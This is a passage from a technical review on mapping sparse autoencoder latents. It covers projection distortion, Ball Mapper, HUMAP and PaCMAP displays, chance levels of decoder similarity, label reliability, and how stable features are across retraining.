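The Wikipedia data are the most similar to a dictionary. A language model turned each paragraph into a vector with 768 coordinates, which the researchers scaled to length one. UMAP kept fewer than one in ten of the true neighbours, but it still produced sensible clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. A map can evidently show broad subjects well and still be a poor guide to which items are closest to one another.

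Methods designed to preserve distances don't solve this. On the Wikipedia data, multidimensional scaling had the best correlation between original and drawn distances, at 0.63 compared with UMAP's 0.23, but its recall rounded to zero and its map was a blur. Most of the original distances were nearly equal, so reproducing them gave the reader little information.

### The dispute over maps of cells

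Chari and Pachter argue that UMAP and t-SNE maps are so distorted that biologists should not use them even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map, using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of neighbours across both lists that appear in only one. The average was consistently above 0.7. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings on the map and in the original data was at most 0.4. For groups of cells that were equally far apart in the original data, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance was 4 to 200 times as large on the map.

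Chari and Pachter's best-known example is a map of cells in the shape of an elephant. They trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping some of the original structure. On two measures, the distances between cell types and the spread within them, the elephant did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE. They concluded that the shapes people see on such maps are arbitrary.

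Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*) reproduced the elephant result on three datasets but objected to the two measures because both concern distances. When they measured neighbours, UMAP and t-SNE kept on average more than 15% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the elephant and PCA kept less than 5%. Predictions of a cell's type from its neighbours in the two-dimensional map were right more than 90% of the time with UMAP and t-SNE, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant and PCA.

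This reply refutes the claim that a UMAP map is as arbitrary as an elephant. It doesn't refute most of the other criticism, and Lause and colleagues say that they address only the elephant argument. The two sides' figures for lost neighbours are consistent. In the earlier example, 6 of 15 neighbours are shared, so recall is 0.4. The two lists contain 24 different latents, so the same result expressed as a Jaccard distance is 1 − 6/24, or 0.75. Recall was below 0.4 for every method that Lause and colleagues tested.

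The two studies do conflict over cell types. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its type less well in the two-dimensional map than in more dimensions, whereas Lause and colleagues found that they predicted it as well or better in the map. The two teams used different datasets and different numbers of neighbours, which may explain the disagreement. Many of the cell-type labels also came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on simulated cells with known types, and UMAP and t-SNE again separated the types, while the elephant-shaped map and PCA did not.

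Both sides advise against calculating anything from positions on the map. They disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which the researcher then tests in the original data. That seems right, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time it takes to check.

The reply is less reassuring for dictionaries than for cells. A misplaced cell usually lands among others of its own type, because a type can have hundreds of members. A family of latents may have only five or ten, so a small error can put a latent among others on a different subject. All three datasets in the reply had fewer than 7,000 cells, and Chari and Pachter found that maps generally lost more neighbours as datasets grew.

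### Testing a map of decoder directions

The published evidence that projection distorts maps of autoencoder latents consists of examples. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped latents for Gemma-2-2B and found two music-album latents that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not in the UMAP projection. Marcílio-Jr and Eler write that their layout preserves both local and global structure, but they support this with a case study rather than a recall score, and they map labels, not decoder directions.

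Kendiukhov's maps of two gene-activity models are shapeless, so UMAP doesn't turn every dictionary into islands. This makes it less likely that the islands on other maps are all artefacts, but doesn't show that any particular island is real.

A mapmaker can test a map directly, because the decoder directions are available in full:

1. Pick 1,000 latents at random and find the exact 15 nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. Even for 12 million latents, this takes only 12 billion dot products.
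2. Calculate recall and trustworthiness for these latents, and colour them on the map by their recall. One region may be much more reliable than another.
3. Redraw the map with several seeds and with n_neighbors at 5, 15 and 50, and note which groups stay together.
4. Make a false dictionary of random directions with the same size and the same overall spread along each axis of variation, and map it with the same settings. If it has as many islands as the real one, the islands are not evidence of families.
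5. For every group or gap that the accompanying text mentions, compare the cosine similarities inside the group with those across the gap.

The fifth step matters most when a conclusion depends on a gap. On Anthropic's immunology map, it would mean comparing the legal-immunity latents with the vaccine latents in decoder space. If the average similarity were 0.30 across the gap and 0.32 within each group, the gap would be mostly an artifact of the projection. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package that can help find such cases by displaying distortion on the map itself.

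Clustering doesn't replace these checks, especially when the clusters come from the same neighbour graph as the layout. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering a two-dimensional layout. They think clustering after reducing the data to between five and ten dimensions, as Anthropic did in 2023, is promising but needs more testing.

### Which readings are safe

The safest use of a map is to find candidate groups of similar latents. Latents with related labels that sit close together are probably more similar than latents picked at random, and a ranked list of similarities can confirm this in seconds. A group that still appears when the seed and n_neighbors change is a better candidate than one seen in a single map. Maps also help expose mistakes, such as a clump of dead latents that the mapmaker forgot to remove.

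Two latents that are far apart on the page may still be related. If UMAP keeps only 8% of the true neighbours, as it did for the Wikipedia paragraphs, then most of a latent's true neighbours are not among the points nearest to it on the page, and someone who searches the surrounding area will miss them.

The distance between two islands doesn't reliably measure how different their subjects are, and an island's size doesn't indicate how varied its latents are. A latent that sits alone on the map may not be isolated in decoder space. A latent with two meanings may not appear between the two groups it belongs to. De Bodt and colleagues describe this last problem in maps of human genotypes, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

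## Which displays have been tried instead of one global picture?

A flat map of a whole dictionary loses most of the true neighbours, so some researchers have tried showing less at once. One system draws only the latents that match a list of concepts and links them in a graph. Another lets the reader zoom from a coarse map into finer ones. PaCMAP is an alternative layout algorithm. Nobody seems to have tested any of these against a plain list of neighbours.

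### Starting from a list of concepts

In Yan and colleagues' SAE Semantic Explorer, the user loads a list of concepts sorted into categories, such as "dog" and "cat" under "animal", and the program looks for matching latents. Yan and colleagues used two lists. THINGSplus, which people compiled, has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories. The other list, which they compiled with a language model, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. The latents came from Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 for each of its 26 layers.

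The program matches concept words to latents by the latents' labels, not their decoder directions. A sentence-embedding model turns the words and labels into vectors, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and their labels, compares the vectors. By default, the program keeps a latent if the cosine similarity between its label and a concept is above 0.5. A search for honey may therefore miss a latent that responds to honey if its label only mentions recipes.

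The program uses the latents' own vectors only to draw the matches, in a UMAP layout beside a Ball Mapper graph. Yan and colleagues don't specify whether these are encoder or decoder vectors, but decoder vectors are the usual choice. Because the program selects latents by label but arranges them by vector, it is still an empirical finding when latents with related labels end up together.

### How Ball Mapper builds a graph

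Dłotko (2019), in *Ball mapper*, introduced the method as a way to summarise the shape of data with a single setting, the radius ε. Applied to latents, it works as follows:

1. Pick a latent that no ball covers yet. Its ball contains every latent within distance ε of it.
2. Repeat until every latent is in at least one ball.
3. Draw one node for each ball.
4. Link two nodes if their balls share at least one latent.

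At most six points on a page can share a nearest neighbour. The graph avoids this limit because a node can have any number of links, but the graph depends on which latents become centres. Suppose five latents, A to E, lie in a row one unit apart, and the radius is 1.

| Centres | Balls | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | {A, B}, {B, C, D}, {D, E} | Three nodes in a chain |
| B, D | {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} | Two linked nodes |
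| B, E | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | Two separate nodes |

The same data and radius can therefore give a connected graph or a broken one. Dłotko also describes a version that always picks the latent farthest from the existing centres, but it doesn't prevent this, because if it starts at B, it picks E next. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing the graph for a range of settings and orderings of the data. Dłotko proposes another check, which is to keep the centres and enlarge the balls. With a radius of 2, the balls around B and E share C and D, so the gap closes.

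Cosine distance is also a problem because it is not a metric. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) defines the method for metric spaces, where a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A detour can be shorter under cosine distance. Two perpendicular directions are at distance 1, but the direction halfway between them is only about 0.29 from each. With a radius of 0.3, one latent at that halfway direction is enough to link two balls whose centres are perpendicular, so a link in the graph is much weaker evidence of similarity than a high cosine similarity between the centres.

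Yan and colleagues choose the radius automatically. Their program computes the cosine distances between all pairs of latents, starts with the radius at which the distribution of distances bends sharply, and multiplies it by 0.9 until no node has more than five latents. The limit keeps nodes readable but splits any larger family. The 17 compass-direction latents that HDBSCAN found in GPT-2 Small would need at least four nodes.

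The limit of five latents per ball also means that mapping a whole dictionary takes a lot of computation. The program compares every centre with every point, so the computation stays low only if there are far fewer balls than points. Dłotko expected this because the graph is meant to be a simplified model of the data. But 12 million latents, at most five to a ball, would need at least 2.4 million balls and about 29 trillion comparisons. Nobody could read a graph with millions of nodes, so this version only makes sense for a selection of latents.

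Loops in the graph also may not represent rings of related concepts. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns that the number of loops mainly reflects how densely the balls cover the data. Some loops do match real structure, however. Dłotko recovered a known ring from 72 photographs of a cat figurine, taken from different angles, with 16,384 pixels each.

### Sugar, honey and bees

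The best example from SAE Semantic Explorer comes from layer 23, where one node contains latents for sugar, honey and bees. Yan and colleagues interpret this node as a boundary between food and animals. Closeness here seems to reflect association as well as resemblance, as around the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The paper doesn't give the similarities between these latents, so honey could be close to both sugar and bees while sugar and bees are nearly perpendicular.

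In another example, a search for "fox" consistently finds latents about Fox News, and their nearest neighbour in the same node is "wolf". This is probably because the channel shares its name with the animal. The latents could also respond to foxes in general, with labels that are too narrow because their strongest examples happened to mention the channel.

The researchers also traced a path of linked nodes between mathematics and computer science. This is weaker evidence, because any two nodes in a connected graph have a path between them, and each link needs only one shared latent. The evidence would be stronger if paths between related subjects were shorter than paths between unrelated ones.

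The two displays showed somewhat different changes across layers. For the THINGSplus concepts, the UMAP layout was dense in the early layers, separated into two large clusters in the middle and recombined later. The Ball Mapper graph had several smaller clusters in the middle layers. Food and electronic devices were mixed in layer 0 and more clearly separated in layer 25.

Yan and colleagues say they present only a few representative cases. One of their stated aims was to check quantitatively whether similar latents have similar meanings, but they report no figures for this. They also don't report a user study or a measure of how many neighbours the graph preserves.

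### What a concept list leaves out

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a concept-first display on users. Their program compares a written query with the labels of 16,384 latents per layer of Gemma-2-2B and recommends the layers with the most matches. It then draws a UMAP layout based on the labels rather than the decoder vectors, and marks the query with a red pin. As the user zooms in, the number of clusters increases from 10 to 30 to 90, each with keywords from its labels.

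Twelve computer science students tried the program and rated the map 4.50 out of 5 on average for helping them understand how latents were distributed. One complained that relevant and irrelevant latents weren't separated enough. The students liked the map, but the study didn't compare it with another display or report how accurately they found latents.

ConceptViz also lets users check a label by running their own text and by changing a latent's activity. In one demonstration, a latent labelled as referring to plants also fired strongly on a text where "plant" meant a factory. A user who only searched the labels would have found this latent but got the wrong impression of what it does.

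Checks like this help only with latents that the search has found. A concept-first display shows only what the user thought to ask about, and few people would list "base64 that decodes to readable text". SAE Semantic Explorer also omits latents that match no concept from its graph, so the closest latent on display may not be the true nearest neighbour.

### Zooming in with HUMAP

Hierarchical UMAP, or HUMAP, keeps the whole dictionary but starts with a map of representative points called landmarks. The reader selects landmarks to open a more detailed map of the points they represent. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021) developed the method for general data in *HUMAP*. Marcílio-Jr and Eler applied it to a dictionary of 36,864 latents that the research group EleutherAI had trained on SmolLM2.

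HUMAP chooses landmarks with random walks on a neighbour graph that has UMAP's weights. At each step, the walk moves to a neighbour with a probability proportional to the link's weight. In the earlier example, latent P had links of weight 1, 0.570, 0.245 and 0.185. These add up to 2, so a walk at P moves to its nearest neighbour half the time. HUMAP starts ten walks of ten steps from every point. The points where the most walks end become landmarks, and the user sets how many to keep.

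This procedure favours latents that appear on many neighbour lists. If a latent is on no other latent's list, no walk that starts elsewhere can reach it, so it is unlikely to become a landmark. The opening map therefore tends to omit isolated latents, but readers can still find them on the more detailed maps.

HUMAP connects the levels with more random walks, which start from each point that isn't a landmark. When a walk reaches a landmark, the walk's starting point joins that landmark's set. The similarity between two landmarks is the number of points their sets share, divided by the size of the largest set. If two sets share 30 points and the largest set has 120, the similarity is 0.25 and the distance is 0.75. HUMAP then applies UMAP's weighting and layout to these distances, and can repeat the process to build a coarser level. The distance between two landmarks therefore depends on how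 much their surroundings overlap, not on the angle between their vectors.

To draw a detailed map, HUMAP assigns each point to one landmark and lays out the points that belong to the selected landmarks. The landmarks start from their old positions and can move only slightly, so the reader doesn't lose track of where things are, but the full maps scored better when Marcílio-Jr and colleagues let the points move freely.

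HUMAP has been compared with UMAP and two other hierarchical methods, HSNE and Multiscale PHATE, on four datasets of 20,000 to 70,000 points. Two datasets were of images, one was of cells and one was synthetic; none was a dictionary. One score was the correlation between distances along the original neighbour graph and distances on the map. HUMAP did best on the top-level maps of both image datasets, though its lead over UMAP on one of them was not statistically significant. On the full map of the cells, Multiscale PHATE and one version of HSNE had better correlations than HUMAP, and HSNE also kept far more of the true neighbours.

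The SmolLM2 map also places latents by their labels, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not compare it with any other display. Their main evidence is that opening a landmark reveals sensible subgroups. One landmark with 20 latents divided into three subgroups: programming tokens and symbols; placeholder markers and code annotations; and list separators. In a punctuation group, they found a latent for dashes and list markers, which they call rare.

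The program draws a landmark as a small circle when few latents belong to it, and presents these landmarks as candidates for rare concepts. But circle size doesn't measure how often a latent fires. A latent for a very common word could have a small circle if few other labels resembled its own.

The marker latents also illustrate a risk of placing latents by their labels. When Marcílio-Jr and Eler asked GPT5-mini for labels, they put double angle brackets around the token on which each latent fired. Of the 21 latents they list under "Markers", 18 have labels that mention angle brackets, and several of these labels add that the word inside doesn't matter. GPT5-mini was almost certainly describing the highlighting in its own instructions. Because the map places latents by their labels, this mistake made them look related. A decoder map doesn't use labels, so the mistake wouldn't have affected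 the latents' positions, which were perhaps far apart.

### Is PaCMAP better than UMAP?

A reader of the HDBSCAN study of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B said that UMAP was outdated and recommended PaCMAP instead. The authors replied that they would try it. The reader had linked to a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post about how models arrange concepts. The commenter called PaCMAP "a better UMAP" but said they didn't know whether it would perform better for this purpose.

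*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020), the paper that introduced PaCMAP, gives a more substantial argument based on how quickly UMAP's forces fade with distance. On a UMAP map of handwritten digits, points three or more units apart exerted little force on each other. UMAP's objective therefore doesn't require distant groups to be arranged correctly.

PaCMAP adds a pull between "mid-near" pairs, which are neither close neighbours nor far apart. For two points at distance r on the page, the three kinds of pairs contribute these terms:

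- Neighbours: (r² + 1) / (r² + 11)
- Mid-near pairs: (r² + 1) / (r² + 10,001)
- Distant pairs: 1 / (r² + 2)

PaCMAP minimises a weighted sum of terms, one for each kind of pair. The neighbour term is already 0.91 at a distance of r = 10, close to its maximum of 1, so moving two neighbours further apart hardly changes it. The mid-near term is only 0.01 at that distance and doesn't reach 0.5 until r = 100, so it still pulls pairs together at much longer distances. PaCMAP relies on this pull early on to arrange the large groups.

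PaCMAP's mid-near pairs give good reason to expect a better arrangement of large regions. But someone looking for a latent's neighbours needs the small neighbourhoods to be right, and mid-near pairs are not meant to improve those. PaCMAP's map is also two-dimensional, so a point can still be the nearest neighbour of at most six others.

The experimental evidence comes from other fields. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues compared PaCMAP with UMAP, t-SNE and other methods on gene-activity data, looking at local structure, global structure and sensitivity to settings. Three of the four researchers had also helped develop PaCMAP. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of PaCMAP and UMAP on decoder directions.

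Such a comparison should give both methods the same starting positions, because TriMap, a related method, lost its global structure in the 2020 paper when it didn't start from a PCA layout.

### Lists and local graphs

A ranked list stays exact however large the dictionary is, and lists also work for other kinds of search. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text they choose.

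However, a list doesn't show how the neighbours relate. A list for a honey latent might contain sugar, syrup, bees and hives without showing that these form two groups. A local graph can show these groups by linking neighbours that are similar to each other. With 15 neighbours there are only 105 pairs, and each link can be labelled with the exact similarity. This would reveal the same kind of boundary as the Ball Mapper node for sugar, honey and bees, without having to choose a radius or centres.

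*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents small graphs of families of latents. Arrows typically run from general latents to more specific ones, and the size of each node shows how often the latent fires. The families are based on how often latents fire together, not on their decoder directions, so they may understate some relationships, such as absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

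The table compares the displays. Its size column gives the largest dictionary researchers have used, except for lists and local graphs, where it gives a size that ordinary computation can handle.

| Display | Keeps | Loses | Size | Choices it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Exact similarities to one latent | Relations among the neighbours | Millions of latents | Starting latent, length of list |
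| Local graph | Exact similarities within a neighbourhood | Everything outside it | Millions, one neighbourhood at a time | Starting latent, number of neighbours, similarity cut-off |
| Concept search with Ball Mapper | Small groups and their overlaps | Latents that match no concept | About 65,000 per layer, with only the matches drawn | Concept list, label threshold, radius, centres, node size |
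| HUMAP | An overview with detail on request | Isolated latents in the overview, many exact neighbours | 36,864 | Levels, landmarks, random walks, freedom to move |
| PaCMAP | Possibly the arrangement of large groups | Many exact neighbours | No published test on a dictionary | Number and weight of each kind of pair |

For someone who already has a relevant latent, a ranked list with a local graph seems best, because it is exact and has few settings to get wrong. The other displays are more useful to someone who doesn't know where to start, but it's unclear how much they help. In the ConceptViz study, each student had to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions". To find out how much the display helps, researchers could give the same task to people who have only a search box and a ranked list, then compare how long each group takes and how well the chosen latents predict negative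 emotions in new text.

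## Are latents that lie close together related?

Neighbours can be ranked exactly by angle, but a small angle does not necessarily mean that two latents have related meanings. To find out whether it does, one needs to know how close the neighbours are, how close they would be by chance, and what else could make them close.

### The level expected by chance

If a dictionary's directions were random, the similarities between them would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/48, or 0.021. With this many dimensions, the similarities would be nearly normally distributed, so about one in 16,000 would be more than 3.84 standard deviations above zero. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a latent's nearest neighbour would therefore have a similarity of about 3.84/48, or 0.08.

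| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Nearest random neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 262,144 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| InceptionV1 (one early layer) | 480 | 7,680 | 0.17 |

The size of the dictionary hardly matters, because even the closest of the 134 million pairs in the smaller Gemma dictionary would have a similarity of only about 0.12.

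These figures are too low if the real directions aren't spread evenly. If the directions lay in only 500 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest random neighbour would have a cosine similarity of 0.17. A component shared by the whole dictionary has a similar effect. Suppose every direction is 0.4 times one common vector plus 0.92 times a random direction of its own. The common vector then adds 0.4², or 0.16, to every pair's cosine similarity. The typical nearest neighbour is at about 0.23, nearly three times the figure in the table, even though no latent is specially related to its neighbours. Subtracting the dictionary's average direction before comparing latents would remove this effect.

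### How close real neighbours are

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in several dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Their graphs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show similarities well above those of random directions, but few latents had an almost identical neighbour.

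In some dictionaries, though, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 and found that the neighbour was dead in every case. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the autoencoder once used both latents for different values of some continuous property, until training shut one of them down to reduce the sparsity penalty. Since one latent in each pair is dead, the closest pairs in that dictionary can't show whether neighbouring latents represent related concepts.

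In the InceptionV1 dictionary, a larger share of latents had a very similar neighbour, and these may be duplicates. The dictionary's penalty adds up the latents' activations, so two copies that each fire at half strength incur the same penalty as one latent at full strength. In an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest activations, training discourages copies because each one uses up one of the k places.

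Most neighbours in the Gemma dictionaries therefore have similarities between chance and near-duplication. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about what decoder similarity means in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which compares two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how alike the two latents' activations were. One pair with a similarity of 0.99 fired on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens.

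The larger dictionary also had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3, almost three times the chance level for a dictionary that small, but none was its counterpart. So two latents can be far too similar for chance to explain and still represent different concepts.

Leask and colleagues also tested how closeness relates to reconstruction by adding latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction because they added new information, while those above 0.7 tended to worsen it because they duplicated information already there. For Gemma Scope, they set the threshold at 0.4. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore indicate redundancy in one model but not in another, so there is no universal threshold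 for calling two latents related.

The 87% figure is probably too high for neighbours within a single dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same activations should contain many near-copies of each other's latents, and near-copies fire together. Within one dictionary, absorption can make a specific latent fire instead of the general latent whose direction it overlaps.

### What can bring two directions together

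Latents can lie close together because they share a concept, as with the San Francisco landmarks around Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, or because of feature splitting. A less obvious cause is that a large dictionary can combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and need only one, which makes its activity sparser.

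If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". Its similarity is 0.5 with "blue circle" and "red square", and zero with "red circle". Its neighbourhood therefore contains both latents for blue things and latents for square things, and similarity alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It represented each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones and explained 55% of the variance. The Albert Einstein latent broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Two latents can thus be close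 because of how the words they respond to are spelled, even if their subjects seem unrelated.

Neighbouring latents can also represent different parts of one continuous variable. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, the autoencoders kept improving as they covered the circle with more latents. If the latents are evenly spaced, neighbours have a similarity of 0.71 with 8 latents and 0.97 with 24. These neighbours are related, but their number depends on the size of the dictionary rather than the number of concepts. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, which the researchers consider more realistic, the autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension and gained little from more.

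Conversely, latents for different parts of the same variable may not lie close together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two temperature latents in Llama 3.1 8B, labelled as cold weather and extreme heat, which fire at opposite ends of the scale. The accompanying paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), took the three most important latents for each of three variables (temperature, colour and day of the week) and tested which similarity measures would group them correctly. Decoder similarity failed, while two measures of which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. The test covered only nine latents, but the result fits the geometry, since two latents that cover distant parts of a curve need not have similar directions.

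Finally, closeness can come from how the autoencoder was trained. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used synthetic data where the correct number of active latents was known. The average size of the similarities between latents was lowest at that number. Autoencoders with too many or too few active latents had a higher average and mixed correlated properties into the same latent. *C²R* (2026) treats high similarity between latents and their nearest neighbours as a sign that latents overlap when they should be separate, and presents a training method that lowers the average. An autoencoder trained with that method would show weaker neighbourhoods in the same model.

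The decoder's random starting values may also affect which latents lie close together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that decoder directions tend to stay near those values. They then trained some dictionaries whose directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, and others whose directions could not move at all. On an automatic test of labels, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and ordinary ones scored 0.90.

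Even so, a neighbourhood need not be accidental, because a small movement is enough to create one. Suppose every latent in a family keeps 0.8 of its random starting direction and adds 0.6 of a common direction. All of them stay within the limit, and every pair in the family has a similarity of 0.6², or 0.36. But when the directions can't move at all, the neighbours are random, even if the individual latents have good labels.

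### Opposite meanings and opposite directions

Across 20 pairs of Gemma Scope latents with opposite meanings, such as happy and sad, in layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity in decoder space was close to that of random pairs. Opposite concepts therefore didn't point in opposite directions, though one might expect them to if closeness in decoder space measured relatedness in a simple way.

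One possible reason is that opposites have a lot in common. Happiness and sadness, for example, are both emotions and appear in similar texts. If half the squared length of each latent's direction comes from a shared "emotion" component and the other half from components that point in opposite directions, the two strong relationships cancel out. The similarity is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the latents would look unrelated.

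Some latents in these dictionaries point in almost exactly opposite directions, but their labels have no obvious connection. In the most extreme pair in layer 10, with a cosine similarity of −0.99, one latent's label is about the word "Great" in phrases and titles, and the other's is about questions and conversions of measurements.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. It found that dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that goes both up and down. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves, for a simple case with a single variable, that the best autoencoder uses one latent if the variable is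 rarely active and two opposite latents if it is active most of the time.

Dense pairs aren't just accidents of training. Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect.

Some pairs of latents respond to different things in different texts. In one layer 12 pair, one latent fired on facts about casinos in one passage and on healthcare in another, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer in the first passage and on a press conference in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pairs track the current topic. A fixed label for either latent would describe whatever passages the labelling model was shown, which would explain why opposite latents have unrelated labels. It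 is unclear, though, whether the most extreme pairs in layer 10 are dense.

### How far labels can be trusted

Nearly every claim that neighbours are related depends on labels, and labels mostly describe a latent's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this gives a false sense of security, using the Golden Gate Bridge latent as its example. According to Anthropic's ratings, the text on which this latent fires at a typical level has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only very high activations, which the critic estimates from a graph to be less than 10% of the latent's activations.

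A commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. This is a fair defence of the label as a description of a latent's main effect, but it helps less in judging whether neighbouring latents are related. If one latent fires strongly on bridges and another on ferries, but nine tenths of each latent's activations are on unrelated text, their labels will suggest a relationship that most of their behaviour doesn't support.

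Labels can also make close latents look unrelated. The two most similar latents in the layer 10 dictionary have a similarity of 0.92, but one label is about weather and the other is about scientific terminology and data analysis. Either the labels are wrong or the directions are close for a reason unrelated to meaning. In layer 20, a pair with a similarity of 0.83 makes more sense, because both labels are about the word "the".

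Latents can get plausible labels even when the model is untrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the latents got labels that scored well on an automatic test.

### Blind tests

The best way to avoid reading too much into labels is to include random groups without telling the rater which groups are real. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to this. Its 13 real groups contain latents from Gemma-2-9B whose decoder directions share a low-dimensional space. It compares these with random groups of the same sizes, three of which passed the same geometric screening.

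Language models described what each group represents and tested the descriptions on new text, but this didn't reliably separate real groups from random ones. Steering the model with the groups didn't either. Steering scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups and from 0.12 to 0.42 for the eight real groups that qualified.

A third test was whether a group as a whole predicted the model's next token better than its best single latent did. Five of the 13 real groups passed, and none of the three random groups did. But three random groups are too few to tell whether real groups pass more often, because even if the pass rates were the same, there would be a 23% chance of all three failing.

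Leask and colleagues ran a larger test using the parts they had found by breaking down latents such as Einstein's. They gave a language model the labels of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. This is decent evidence that shared components of decoder directions have shared meanings. The test wasn't fully blind, because each part's label came from latents that contain it, which could include the correct answer. This overlap may have had little effect, since each part belongs to about 85 latents on average.

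Neither test is about ordinary neighbourhoods. A direct test could work like this:

1. Pick 1,000 live latents at random and form a group from each one and its five nearest neighbours.
2. For each group, make a second one with the same starting latent and five random latents that fire about as often as the neighbours.
3. Show a rater texts from every level of activation instead of labels, and ask which group belongs together.
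4. Report the results separately for each range of similarity, and for groups that do and don't share a common word.
5. Repeat the test on a dictionary whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. Raters should score about 50%, so a much higher score would mean that the procedure gives away the answer.

With 1,000 groups, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The breakdown by similarity would be more useful to mapmakers than the overall score, because it would show the similarity below which a latent's neighbours are no more related to it than random latents are.

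### Do neighbourhoods survive retraining?

If neighbourhoods come from the model, they should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

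Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs, and only 30% were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels, so a single dictionary can miss concepts that another run would find.

Paulo and Belrose's examples show roughly what the similarity values mean. A pair at 0.97 had matching labels about adverbs such as "often", and both latents in a pair at 0.75 responded to percentage signs. In a pair at 0.44, one label was about abbreviations in legal citations and the other about punctuation. But below 0.7 the researchers picked pairs where one label scored well and the other badly, which exaggerates the contrast.

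They also learned from DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Since decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values, similarities between the dictionaries for different layers may partly come from the shared seed.

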